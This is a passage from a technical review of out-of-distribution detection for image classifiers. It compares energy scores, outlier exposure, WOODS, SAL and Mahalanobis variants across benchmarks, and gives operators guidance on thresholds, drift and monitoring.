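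A simulation supports the same conclusion. Abbas and colleagues reused the three ID clusters from SAL's simulation but centred the outliers 20 units to the right of the origin instead of 10. They report an error rate of 12.5%, compared with SAL's 6.4%. The comparison is rough because the Medix paper applies the 12.5% to ID inputs among the candidates in one place and to OOD inputs that the filter missed in another.

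Medix also did well in some tests that have no SAL result. With 300K Random Images in the wild data, CIFAR-100 as the ID data and SVHN as a new OOD source, its FPR95 was 41.29%, compared with 69.41% for WOODS and 68.80% for OE. AUROC hardly differed, at 87.25% for Medix and 86.76% for WOODS, so the improvement is concentrated near the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. With a ResNet-50, FPR95 on Places365 was 4.13% for Medix and 47.85% for WOODS. But with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID data and Textures as OOD data, WOODS had the lower FPR95, at 5.43% compared with 7.53% for Medix.

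Abbas and colleagues also tested whether any filter would work. They flagged the wild images with the lowest MSP and trained the same detector on them. On CIFAR-100, the detector had an FPR95 of 35.43% on SVHN and 55.54% on Textures, both far worse than OE without a filter. SAL had failed in a similar way with the GradNorm filter.

All of the Medix experiments use π = 0.5, so half of the wild inputs are OOD, which is far more than most operators would expect. SAL's main results use π = 0.1, and it is unclear how well a median would detect OOD inputs when they make up such a small share of the data.

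### From unfamiliar images to false answers

Language models produce large amounts of unlabelled text that mixes true and false statements, so the filter-and-train idea applies to them with few changes. HaloScope (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) uses this idea to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. It takes the model's internal representation of each answer, subtracts the average and finds the directions along which the representations vary most. Answers with large squared projections on these directions become candidate hallucinations. A small classifier then learns to separate the candidates from the remaining answers.

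Unlike SAL, HaloScope does not need a labelled set of familiar examples, though it uses a small labelled set to choose its settings. It still assumes that the unwanted examples stand out along a few leading directions, which is harder to justify for false answers than for pictures of new objects. The direction of greatest variation might reflect an answer's topic or length, and a classifier trained on the resulting split would learn to recognise topic or length instead of falsehood. Without a labelled reference set, the operator needs checked answers to find out which the classifier has learned.

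Abbas and colleagues also group VLMGuard (2024) with SAL, because it filters outliers explicitly with a threshold. VLMGuard uses unlabelled data to protect vision-language models from malicious prompts. People who write such prompts may change them to avoid detection, so the assumption that future outliers will resemble those in the wild data is less safe than it is for photographs.

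## What independent comparisons show

Most of the results so far come from the papers that introduced the methods. Their authors chose the networks, the OOD sets and the settings, so it matters whether the gains hold when others make those choices. The largest comparison is the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, which covers about 40 methods. It isn't fully independent, because its contributors include Yixuan Li, who co-wrote the papers on the energy score, ReAct, WOODS and SAL, as well as Yiyou Sun, the first author of ReAct, and Xuefeng Du, the first author of SAL. Even so, several of its results are unfavourable to the energy score.

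### MSP, energy and OE on the same networks

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times per method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For post-hoc scores on the full ImageNet, they used a pretrained ResNet-50. They tuned each detector on OOD images from classes that don't appear in the test sets. Earlier papers, including those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis score, tuned on the test data, which makes a detector look better than it would be in use.

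For each CIFAR dataset, the near-OOD images come from the other CIFAR dataset and from Tiny ImageNet. For ImageNet, they come from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images in 980 other categories, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-picked images. The outliers used to train OE came from 597 ImageNet classes for CIFAR and 800 for ImageNet-200, all outside the test sets. The table gives AUROC.

| ID data | Near, MSP (%) | Near, energy (%) | Near, OE (%) | Far, MSP (%) | Far, energy (%) | Far, OE (%) |
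|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 87.58 | 94.82 | 90.73 | 91.21 | 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 80.91 | 88.30 | 77.76 | 79.77 | 81.41 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 82.50 | 84.84 | 90.13 | 90.86 | 89.02 |
| ImageNet | 76.02 | 75.89 | not run | 85.23 | 89.47 | not run |

On far-OOD images, energy beats MSP in every row. The gains on CIFAR are about half those Liu and colleagues reported, at 0.5 points instead of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 instead of 4.0 on CIFAR-100. The OOD sets differ, so exact agreement would be surprising.

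On near-OOD images, energy performs worse than MSP in three of the four rows. The CIFAR-10 difference is no larger than the variation between training runs, and the ImageNet difference is tiny. But on ImageNet-200, the 0.84-point gap is more than ten times the standard deviation between runs.

The identity that links the two scores suggests a reason. Rearranged, it reads

−E(x) = f_max − log MSP

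For the same largest logit, an input with an MSP of 0.5 has a negative energy 0.69 higher than one with an MSP close to 1. Energy therefore rates the less confidently classified input as more likely to be in-distribution. This does little harm with images of house numbers, whose largest logits tend to be low. But a new kind of animal may produce a high logit for a known animal, and a probability split between two known classes can then be a useful sign that the image is OOD. If this explanation is right, the largest logit alone should do better than energy, and it does slightly. It scored 82.90% on near-OOD images for ImageNet-200 and 76.46% for ImageNet, and it was also marginally ahead of energy on far-OOD images.

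Reshaping the activations gives mixed results too. On ImageNet, ReAct raised energy's far-OOD AUROC from 89.47% to 93.67% and its near-OOD AUROC from 75.89% to 77.38%. ASH raised them further, to 95.74% and 78.17%. On CIFAR-10, ReAct was slightly worse than plain energy, and ASH's far-OOD AUROC was only 78.49%, almost 13 points below plain energy's. Both methods were also much less accurate on ImageNet when Zhang and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with vision transformers.

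### Where outlier training stops helping

OE has the highest AUROC of the three methods in every CIFAR column, but its advantage depends on which images it trains on. For CIFAR-100, it gained 8.0 points over MSP on near-OOD images but only 3.7 on far-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training outliers, which resemble Tiny ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that OE hardly helps a CIFAR-100 classifier reject CIFAR-10 images. If that was also true here, AUROC on Tiny ImageNet must have risen by about 16 points to produce the 8.0-point average gain on near-OOD images.

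On far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, KNN reached an AUROC of 82.40% without training on outliers, a point above OE. KNN scores images using distances between features. On ImageNet-200, outlier training lowered far-OOD AUROC from 90.13% to 89.02%. Zhang and colleagues did not try outlier training on the full ImageNet, because outliers that share no class with the test sets are hard to find and no outlier-training method had yet worked at that scale.

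*OpenOOD*, the paper for the benchmark's 2022 release, had already concluded that extra data "seems not necessary or requires further exploration". It reached this conclusion even though some training outliers belonged to the same classes as the test images, which should have made outlier training look better than it was.

The main results don't include WOODS or SAL. The most similar method they include is UDG, a 2021 method that uses clustering to remove ID images from an impure set of outliers. On ImageNet-200, UDG had a near-OOD AUROC of 74.30%, nine points below MSP, and it reduced classification accuracy from 86.37% to 68.11%. The benchmark supplied outliers that were meant to contain no ID images, so UDG had the drawbacks of filtering with almost nothing to remove. The result is therefore weak evidence of how UDG would perform on a real mixture.

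### A small, specialised dataset

Shah's study of apple leaves, which includes WOODS, is independent of the groups that developed these methods. Shah fine-tuned a ResNet-18 classifier with ImageNet weights on 8,527 leaf photographs. The wild set combined 15% of the training photographs, which Shah had held back, with pictures from ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them.

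The next table averages AUROC over the three OOD sets (cars, textures and flowers) and adds three methods to the four compared earlier.

| Method | Outliers in training | Average AUROC (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | none | 55.7 | 93.4 |
| Energy, post-hoc | none | 56.6 | 93.4 |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | none | 79.6 | 94.2 |
| WOODS | wild | 80.4 | 91.6 |
| OE | clean | 87.7 | 93.6 |
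| Energy fine-tuning | clean | 94.4 | 92.3 |
| Sixth class for outliers | clean | 100.0 | 94.4 |

Post-hoc energy is no real improvement on MSP here. It is 3.4 points better on cars, 0.2 better on textures and 1.1 worse on flowers, though Shah calls the gain meaningful. For flowers, the main results table gives MSP an AUROC of 41.5%, while the text gives 58%. The two add up to almost exactly 100%, so one of them probably comes from a score with its sign reversed, but MSP is poor at either value.

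WOODS is less than a point ahead of a method that used no OOD data. That method replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so the network can reject all five classes. It also kept 2.6 points more accuracy than WOODS. Half of the wild set was OOD, which is a high share. Many real deployments will collect a much smaller share, which would give WOODS less to learn from, although Shah expects the share to be even larger in practice.

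WOODS was unstable at first because its penalty multipliers overshot. Their step size was 0.1, the smallest that Katz-Samuels and colleagues had tried, and the penalty weight β grew every epoch until it passed 20. Validation accuracy fell by 20%, and the energies of ID leaves rose from about −8 towards zero. Shah cut the step size to 0.001, raised the permitted ID rejection α from 0.05 to 0.1 and capped β at 5. Training became stable, but with a looser limit on rejecting ID leaves.

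Energy fine-tuning beat OE on all three OOD sets, by 12.6 points on flowers. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' 2020 result but not with the 2022 rerun, where the two losses performed about equally. Shah set the two margins at the median energies of the validation leaves and validation outliers, which may have helped. The comparison used one dataset and only small hyperparameter searches, so it doesn't settle which loss is better.

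The simplest method in the table, training with a sixth class for outliers, also performed best. Shah treats it as an upper bound because it needs labelled outliers from the start, but OE and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 pictures. The main difference is that the six-class network started from the ImageNet weights, while the other two started from the finished leaf classifier. Leaves are so unlike everything else in the experiment that an ordinary classifier could learn the boundary. An operator with a narrow set of known classes and some clean outliers should try adding an outlier class before anything more elaborate.

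### Mahalanobis-type scores

The Mahalanobis score fits a mean μ_c for each class and a covariance matrix Σ to the last-layer features of the ID data. For an input with features h, the distance is

D(h) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

A larger distance means a less familiar input. The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the normal spread of the ID features in that direction. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A deviation of 2 adds (2/2)² = 1 to the distance if it is in the first feature and (2/0.5)² = 16 if it is in the second. The score can also respond to feature changes in the null space of the last layer, which do not affect the logits.

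The Mahalanobis score has two common refinements. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the ID features regardless of class. A deviation unrelated to the classes raises both distances, so its effect largely cancels. Mahalanobis++ rescales every feature vector to length one before fitting. Relative Mahalanobis++ combines the two.

In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the original score had an AUROC of 55.44% on near-OOD images for ImageNet, barely better than guessing. The relative version reached 76.99%, which was higher than MSP's AUROC.

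Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested all four versions and 17 other post-hoc scores on a harder set of images, taken from ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier re-annotation had failed to place 2,597 of that set's 50,000 images in any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators checked each of the 2,597 using reverse image search and a language model's description. They found that 962 did show an ImageNet class, and they could not decide on another 980. The remaining 655 belong to classes outside ImageNet, such as a tayra that had been labelled "weasel" and a black-footed cat that had been labelled "lynx".

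The next table averages a selection of the scores over eight classifiers.

| Score | Average FPR95 (%) | Lowest FPR95 (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 70.3 | 64.4 | 79.6 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 72.1 | 65.0 | 78.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 73.2 | 66.4 | 78.8 |
| Energy | 73.3 | 67.2 | 73.3 |
| Energy with ReAct | 75.2 | 66.7 | 71.6 |
| MSP | 78.4 | 70.5 | 74.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.7 | 66.7 | 75.4 |
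| ASH | 92.2 | 86.4 | 59.6 |

No combination of classifier and score accepted fewer than 64.4% of the OOD images. Mahalanobis++ or its relative version had the lowest FPR95 for six of the eight classifiers, though the top two scores were never more than a few points apart. With 655 images, the standard error is almost two points, so the order of the top scores is uncertain, but ASH clearly performed poorly.

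Energy had a lower FPR95 than MSP on seven of the eight classifiers but a higher AUROC on only three. The largest logit alone had a higher AUROC than energy on all eight, which fits the explanation above.

ReAct's results depend heavily on the network's weights. On the ResNet-50 in this comparison, ReAct raised energy's FPR95 from 88.9% to 96.9%. Its best published results also came from a ResNet-50, but one with different trained weights. With the weights Rozumnyi and colleagues used, even the best of all 21 scores accepted 31.4% of iNaturalist plants, whereas ReAct accepted 20.38% in its own paper.

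The FPR95 of 64.4% was measured on pictures that people had already mistaken for a known class, so it is not a typical error rate. ImageNet's training labels probably contain the same kind of mistake. If the classifier was trained on tayras labelled "weasel", we would expect it to treat another tayra as in-distribution.

### Familiar pictures in the OOD test sets

The opposite mistake, a picture of a known class in an OOD test set, is more common in older benchmarks. If such pictures make up a share q of the test set, then

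measured FPR95 = (1 − q) × true FPR95 + q × share of the familiar pictures accepted

Contamination can also put detectors in the wrong order. Take two invented detectors and a test set in which 40% of the pictures are familiar:

| Detector | OOD pictures accepted (%) | Familiar pictures accepted (%) | Measured FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 15 | 40 | 25 |

Detector A is better at both tasks, but B scores higher because it wrongly rejects more familiar pictures. Both can still accept 95% of the official ID test images, since familiar pictures from another source may look different from those images.

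The 40% is realistic for ImageNet. The NINCO team drew 400 pictures from each of 11 popular OOD sets and removed every one that contained an object from an ImageNet class. Only 2,715 of the 4,400 pictures were left, including 153 from Places and 208 from SSB-hard. Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD results for ImageNet rest partly on SSB-hard, so a difference of 0.1 points between energy and MSP in those results is not meaningful.

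Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the full sets with the cleaned samples, using their most accurate classifier and the best of the 21 scores for each set. Average FPR95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. FPR95 fell from 40.2% to 15.1% on Species, a set of animal, plant and fungus photographs, and from 25.3% to 9.2% on Places. On 7 of the 11 sets, a different score performed best after cleaning.

Some of those changes at the top may be chance, because the cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 pictures. Picking the best of 21 scores on a small sample also slightly inflates the result. Neither effect is likely to explain a fall of ten points. Judging from the figures, the detectors accepted very roughly 35% of the pictures removed from Places and 59% of those removed from Species. Many of the removed pictures must have looked quite unlike ordinary ImageNet pictures, perhaps because the known object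 was only a small part of the scene. Detectors can easily disagree about such pictures, which affects the ranking.

The CIFAR benchmarks have the same problem to varying degrees. Only about 3.6% of the pictures in Places365 overlapped, but *OpenOOD* also removed 2,502 of the 10,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures because they belonged to CIFAR-100 classes. A perfect detector for CIFAR-100 would accept those pictures as in-distribution, so on the uncleaned Tiny ImageNet set it would appear to miss a quarter of the OOD data.

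*In or Out?* (2023), the paper that introduced NINCO, concludes that many detectors work better than people had thought. It also finds that many combinations of detector and classifier fail even simple checks, so a good result with one classifier may not hold for another, as the ReAct results above show.

### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues think the approach itself is mistaken, so better test sets would not satisfy them. Besides objecting that MSP confuses doubt between known classes with unfamiliarity, they object to scores based on features, such as Mahalanobis. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, but its training does not reward features that separate those classes from everything else. A new kind of input can therefore have features similar to those of familiar inputs.

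For example, they trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning the features that distinguish cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, hardly better than guessing.

Li and colleagues then measured how much of the error comes from the features themselves. For each of four ImageNet classifiers, they trained a linear "oracle" on labelled ID and OOD features, which no real detector would have. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate ID from OOD features on difficult OOD sets. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features.

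The oracle experiment gives a useful estimate of how much information the features hold, but it does not prove a limit, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary. If the ID features formed a ball and the OOD features a shell around it, a linear oracle would do no better than chance, while distance from the centre would separate them perfectly.

In a more convincing experiment, they next reduced the features to between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that worked best for a particular OOD set. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than ten points on average, which means that irrelevant directions caused much of its error. But the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so an operator can't tell which directions to keep without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

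Despite this criticism, a score that measures the wrong thing can still be useful if what it measures usually goes together with being out-of-distribution. On NINCO, whose images people checked by hand, the best classifier in Rozumnyi and colleagues' comparison reached an AUROC of 96.7% with Mahalanobis++. Larger models with more training data also did far better than a plain ResNet-50. On ImageNet-OOD, which is drawn from the larger ImageNet-21k, the lowest FPR95 was 64.1% for the ResNet-50 and 18.8% for the best classifier. Li and colleagues argue, however, that scale doesn't remove the problem.

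But the better classifier had also trained on ImageNet-21k, which has roughly 22,000 classes, before it learned the final 1,000, so its training had probably already included many of the "unfamiliar" classes. The improvement is real, but it supports Li and colleagues' central claim that a detector needs information from outside the ID classes.

An experiment with vision-language models points the same way. These models compare a picture with written class names, so an operator can add names of things that are not in the ID data and reject pictures that match those better. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried this with eight models on their 655 images:

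| Names added to the ImageNet classes | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| None, best score for each model | 77.8 |
| 5,000 names from a dictionary, chosen to be far from the ImageNet classes | 74.6 |
| About 19,600 lookalikes suggested by GPT-5.4 | 58.6 |
| The true names of the OOD classes | 13.8 |

The last row is a limit, not a usable detector, because no operator knows the true names in advance. It shows that the models' features could separate most of these pictures, but the other detectors lacked a good description of the alternatives.

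Li and colleagues argue that outlier exposure doesn't solve the problem either, because it only makes the network uncertain about selected inputs. This is a fair criticism of OE with MSP, since the score still depends on uncertainty between known classes. It applies less to energy fine-tuning, WOODS and SAL, which train the detection score directly to separate ID data from outliers. This training closely matches the detection task if the outliers at test time come from the same source as those used in training, but with a new source, the detector only measures whether an input resembles the old outliers.

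### Which gains others have reproduced

The evidence is thinnest for the methods that learn from wild data. No neutral test of SAL appears to have been published. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) presents the original SAL experiments again and is not a replication. The closest to an outside test is *LoD* (2025), which compares a rival method with SAL on SAL's own CIFAR set-up. It treats SAL as the strongest earlier method and reports that the rival's FPR95 on Textures is lower than SAL's by 0.94 points at π = 0.1, 1.92 at π = 0.5 and 3.10 at π = 0.9. This comparison uses the same data as the SAL experiments and was run by people with a competing method, so it can't show whether SAL works elsewhere.

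For WOODS, the apple-leaf study leaves out the most important comparison, which is with OE and energy fine-tuning on the same mixture.

| Published gain | Results in other comparisons |
|---|---|
| Energy over MSP | Reproduced on far-OOD images for CIFAR and ImageNet; mostly absent on near-OOD images; negligible on apple leaves |
| ReAct over plain energy | Reproduced on ImageNet with one set of ResNet-50 weights; reversed on harder images with another set; absent on CIFAR-10 |
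| OE over MSP | Reproduced on CIFAR and apple leaves; reversed on far-OOD images for ImageNet-200 |
| Energy fine-tuning over OE | Reproduced on apple leaves only |
| WOODS over MSP | Reproduced on apple leaves, after changes to the training algorithm |
| WOODS over OE on the same mixture | No neutral test |
| SAL over WOODS | No neutral test |

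## Setting the threshold and checking the detector in use

Results vary so much between networks and datasets that an operator has to test a detector on the system where it will run. The basic checks need only ID images not used in training and a log of the scores in deployment. The same checks work for the energy score, WOODS and SAL because each gives one number per input.

### Choosing the threshold

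Conformal prediction is a method for setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, and *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) applies it to an OOD threshold. To set a threshold on energy, the method sorts the energies of N held-out ID images from lowest to highest. For 95% acceptance, the threshold is the energy in position 0.95 × (N + 1), rounded up, which is the 951st for 1,000 images. A new ID image then has at least a 95% chance of passing, provided it comes from the same distribution as the held-out images.

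This guarantee holds on average over the sets of 1,000 images that the operator might have drawn. For any one set, the true acceptance rate has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or 0.69 points, so it usually lies within 1.4 points of 95%. The false-alarm rate, the share of ID inputs rejected, is therefore usually between 3.6% and 6.4%. The 1.4-point margin becomes 4.3 points with 100 images and 0.4 points with 10,000.

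An operator who needs a firm limit on false alarms can choose a more lenient threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for one that keeps the false-alarm rate below a target with a stated probability. For a 5% limit, 90% confidence and 1,000 images, the same kind of calculation sets the threshold at the 960th energy instead of the 951st. The expected false-alarm rate falls to 4.1%, but the detector also accepts slightly more OOD inputs.

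Acceptance estimates are less precise for individual classes than for the whole validation set. Shah had 2,508 validation leaves, enough to estimate overall acceptance to within 0.9 points, but only 189 of them show powdery mildew, so the margin for that class is 3.1 points. Checking each class separately is still useful, because a problem in a rare class may barely change the overall rate.

OOD images in the held-out set push the threshold up. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why such contamination makes standard conformal tests raise fewer false alarms than intended. Suppose 2% of the set is OOD and has the highest energies. A threshold that accepts 95% of the whole set then accepts 96.9% of its ID images, and it lets more OOD inputs through in deployment.

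The operator should set the threshold again after every change to the network, using images that played no part in choosing its settings.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs and 1% of them are OOD. At 95% ID acceptance, the 9,900 ID inputs cause 495 false alarms. A detector with an FPR of 33%, about what the plain energy score achieved on CIFAR-10, catches 67 of the 100 OOD inputs, so 67 of its 562 alarms are correct.

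With an FPR of 1.88%, SAL's average on CIFAR-100, about 98 of 593 alarms are right. The detector misses 2 OOD inputs instead of 33, but the person checking the alarms still has to go through the same 495 false ones. The share of correct alarms depends much more on how common OOD inputs are:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Alarms that are right, FPR 33% | Alarms that are right, FPR 1.88% |
|---|---|---|
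| 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 11.9% | 16.5% |
| 10% | 59.8% | 68.6% |

Accepting 99% of ID inputs would cut the false alarms from 495 to 99. If the first detector still caught 67 OOD inputs, 40% of its alarms would be right. It would probably catch fewer, and an operator can't tell from FPR95 how many, so one who plans to accept 99% of ID inputs should compare detectors at that rate.

One can also directly control the share of alarms that are wrong. To compute an input's p-value, count the held-out images whose energy is at least as high as the input's, add one, and divide by N + 1. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once, then sets a cut-off for the whole batch that keeps the expected share of wrong alarms below a target. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) also treats outlier detection as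 multiple testing, and gives bounds on the share itself rather than its expected value.

This procedure needs a large held-out set. With 1,000 held-out images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. For a batch of 10,000 inputs and a target of 20% wrong alarms, the procedure raises either no alarms or at least 50. With 10,000 held-out images, it can raise as few as five.

### Estimating π from the alarm rate

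In terms of alarms, the contamination identity gives this lower limit on π:

π ≥ (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

If a detector falsely rejects 5% of in-distribution inputs and rejects 11.2% of all inputs, at least 6.2/95, or 6.5%, of the inputs are OOD. The true figure is higher if the detector accepts some OOD inputs. With an FPR of 33%, meaning that it accepts 33% of OOD inputs, the figure would be 10%.

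The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of the false-alarm rate. With 1,000 held-out images, the true rate could be 6.4%, which would lower the limit to 5.1%. When π is 1%, the same detector has an alarm rate of 5.6%, which is too close to the estimated false-alarm rate of 5% to show that any inputs are OOD.

An operator can check SAL's filter in the same way before training on its output. If 95% of held-out ID inputs score below the filter's threshold, about 5% of a wild set with no OOD inputs will score above it and be flagged. The error rates that Du and colleagues measured on Textures imply that the filter flagged 10.3% of the wild images at π = 0.1 but only 6.1% at π = 0.05. If the flagged share is close to 5%, the operator should inspect a sample of the flagged inputs before training.

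### Choosing settings without OOD labels

In the stationary tests, Katz-Samuels and colleagues tuned WOODS on known OOD images from the same dataset as the test images. They used about a fifth of each OOD set for this, so the published results may be better than the method would achieve in use. They tuned OE and energy fine-tuning with the same kind of images, but tried six combinations of settings for WOODS and only three for each of the others. In the non-stationary tests, they took the validation images from 300K Random Images instead of the test sets, which is closer to a real deployment.

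An appendix to the WOODS paper describes how to choose settings without OOD labels:

1. Train one detector for each combination of settings.
2. Set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of held-out ID images.
3. Choose the detector that accepts the fewest held-out wild images.

This works for the same reason as WOODS itself. The theory is more useful here than for training because the error bound depends on the small set of finished detectors rather than on how much a network can memorise, but the bound still grows as 1/π.

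Suppose two detectors have FPRs of 10% and 20%. At π = 0.1, they accept 86.5% and 87.5% of wild inputs. With 1,000 held-out ID images and 10,000 wild ones, each acceptance rate has a standard error of about 0.7 points, mostly from the threshold. With 10,000 of each, the standard error is 0.4 points. The errors partly cancel when the detectors are compared, because both score the same images, but small differences between settings will still be hard to detect.

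SAL's filter threshold can be set using only ID data. Du and colleagues list fixed values for the other training settings but describe no validation set, so it is unclear how they chose those values or whether the same ones would suit another dataset.

### When familiar inputs change

Alarms can also rise because familiar inputs have started to look different. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how far off a fixed threshold can be in 96 settings with image, text and document data. Thresholds meant to reject 10% of ID inputs rejected 19.4% of new ID inputs on average when set on training data, compared with 10.0% when set on held-out test data.

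Balachandran attributes the difference to drift. Some of it may be the usual gap between data a model was fitted to and new data, which is another reason to use held-out images. An operator who assumed a 10% false-alarm rate and saw 19.4% of inputs flagged would conclude that at least 10.4% of inputs were OOD, even if none were.

Without labels, no method can always tell drift from new kinds of input. Suppose the target is 5% false alarms, 10% of inputs are OOD, and these look exactly like the 5% of ID inputs with the highest energies. That high-energy region then contains 14.5% of all inputs (0.9 × 5% + 10%). Drift could produce the same stream with no OOD inputs in it. To stay within 5% false alarms in that case, a detector can flag at most 5% of all inputs, which is about 34% of the region, so it catches at most about 34% of the OOD inputs. Balachandran proves the general limit, α / (π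 + α(1 − π)), where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and π is the fraction of inputs that are OOD.

Balachandran's own method, CDC, stays within the target by limiting how many inputs it flags. It estimates an upper limit on π from the unlabelled stream and flags at most a share α × (1 − upper limit) of all inputs. With α at 10% and an upper limit of 20%, it flags at most 8% of inputs. Even if every alarm were wrong, the false alarms would be no more than 10% of the ID inputs. In 1,695 tests with drift, false alarms averaged 4.2%. In the median test, CDC caught 67% of the OOD inputs that a correctly set threshold would have caught. These results come from one preprint by the method's inventor.

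Checking a random sample of the alarms by hand is a simpler solution. Suppose the alarm rate is 11.2% and a person checks 100 alarms. If about 60 are OOD, false alarms make up 4.5% of all inputs, which is what the threshold should produce. If only 10 are OOD, false alarms make up 10.1% of all inputs and the ID data have changed. The operator then needs new labelled ID images and a new threshold.

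Checking accepted inputs is harder when OOD inputs are rare. In the example with 1% OOD inputs and an FPR of 33%, only about one accepted input in 290 is a missed outlier.

### When to collect new wild data

If the checked alarms or a sample of accepted inputs include a new kind of OOD input, the wild data may be out of date. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and π = 0.1, the FPR95 of WOODS on SVHN was 0.52% when the wild data included house numbers and 71.67% when it didn't. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the figures were 0.15% and 5.70%. Retraining on updated wild data can therefore lower FPR95 greatly, but some classifiers need it much less than others.

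If familiar inputs have changed, the operator should refresh the labelled ID data before retraining so that the detector doesn't learn to reject the new versions. The wild data should be a random sample of everything the system received. A set of only alarms contains the most unusual ID inputs, and training on it would teach the detector to reject more of them. At π = 0.01, a random sample needs about 100,000 inputs to include 1,000 OOD ones.

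Some detectors update continuously by storing inputs they classify as OOD and comparing later inputs with them. Balachandran found that when OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, the stored collection became more than 90% ID inputs. Average AUROC was 16.3 points lower than for the same detector without updates, and 11.4 points lower in a repeat with new random seeds.

This happens because each mistake makes further mistakes more likely. Let ρ be the share of the collection that is actually ID. In these experiments, the chance that the next stored input was ID was close to a + bρ, with b around 0.95. The share settles where ρ = a + bρ, or ρ = a / (1 − b). For example, if a is 4.5%, ρ settles at 90%.

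Balachandran breaks this loop by judging new inputs against a fixed reference set instead of the growing collection. With this change, the share of wrongly stored inputs never exceeded 11.1% in the main experiments. But the corrected detector ranks inputs exactly as it would without updates, so its AUROC doesn't improve. Occasionally retraining the detector, starting from a classifier trained only on labelled data, seems a better use of effort, as long as the operator compares the old and new detectors before switching.

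### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Anyone who can send inputs to a deployed system can influence its wild data. The guarantees for WOODS and SAL assume that those data are random draws, so they don't cover inputs that somebody has selected. WOODS limits ID rejection, which SAL does not, but this gives only partial protection because a detector can stay within the limit and still reject half of one class, as in the earlier truck example.

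Sensible precautions are to limit how much of the wild set comes from any one source, remove near-duplicates, and keep fixed, trusted ID and OOD test sets. If the acceptance rate for one class falls sharply after retraining, that is a reason to keep the old detector and trace the source of the new wild data.

An adversary may also make small changes to an OOD input so that the detector accepts it. The published WOODS and SAL results are for unaltered images, so a low FPR95 doesn't show that either method would withstand such changes. Training can help, as outlier mining did in 2020 experiments by Chen, Li and colleagues.

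The energy score can't fall by more than the largest rise in any logit. After energy fine-tuning, one diseased leaf in Shah's study had an energy of −9.4 and one flower had −1.4. With a threshold halfway between them, at −5.4, the detector accepts the flower only if at least one logit rises by 4 or more.

A small change in the pixels can cause a large change in the logits, so a wide energy gap is not enough to make a detector robust. Fine-tuning on outliers widens the gap but doesn't limit this sensitivity. An operator who expects deliberate evasion needs to measure FPR on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones.

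### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Too many false alarms from the first day | Threshold set on training images or on an earlier version of the network | Set it again on held-out ID images |
| Alarm rate rises suddenly | New kind of OOD input, or a change in familiar inputs | Look at 100 random alarms |
| Most alarms are wrong, but the false-alarm rate is on target | OOD inputs are rare | Compare detectors at 99% ID acceptance |
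| Very few alarms, and users report missed outliers | OOD images in the held-out set, or OOD inputs close to known classes | Look at the held-out images with the highest energies; test on similar unknown classes |
| One class causes most of the false alarms | That class looks different or is more common in deployment | Measure acceptance for each class |
| During OE training, predictions on ID images become nearly uniform | Outlier loss too heavily weighted, or learning rate too high | Plot the two losses separately; reduce the weight or the learning rate |
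| During WOODS training, accuracy falls and ID energies rise towards zero | Penalty weight β growing without limit | Plot λ and β after each epoch; reduce the step size for λ and cap β |
| SAL's filter flags only about 5% of wild inputs | Few OOD inputs, or OOD inputs with small gradients | Look at a sample of the candidates before training |
| After retraining, the detector rejects inputs it used to accept | Outdated ID labels, or wild data that somebody has manipulated | Compare both versions on a fixed trusted set; trace the source of the new data |
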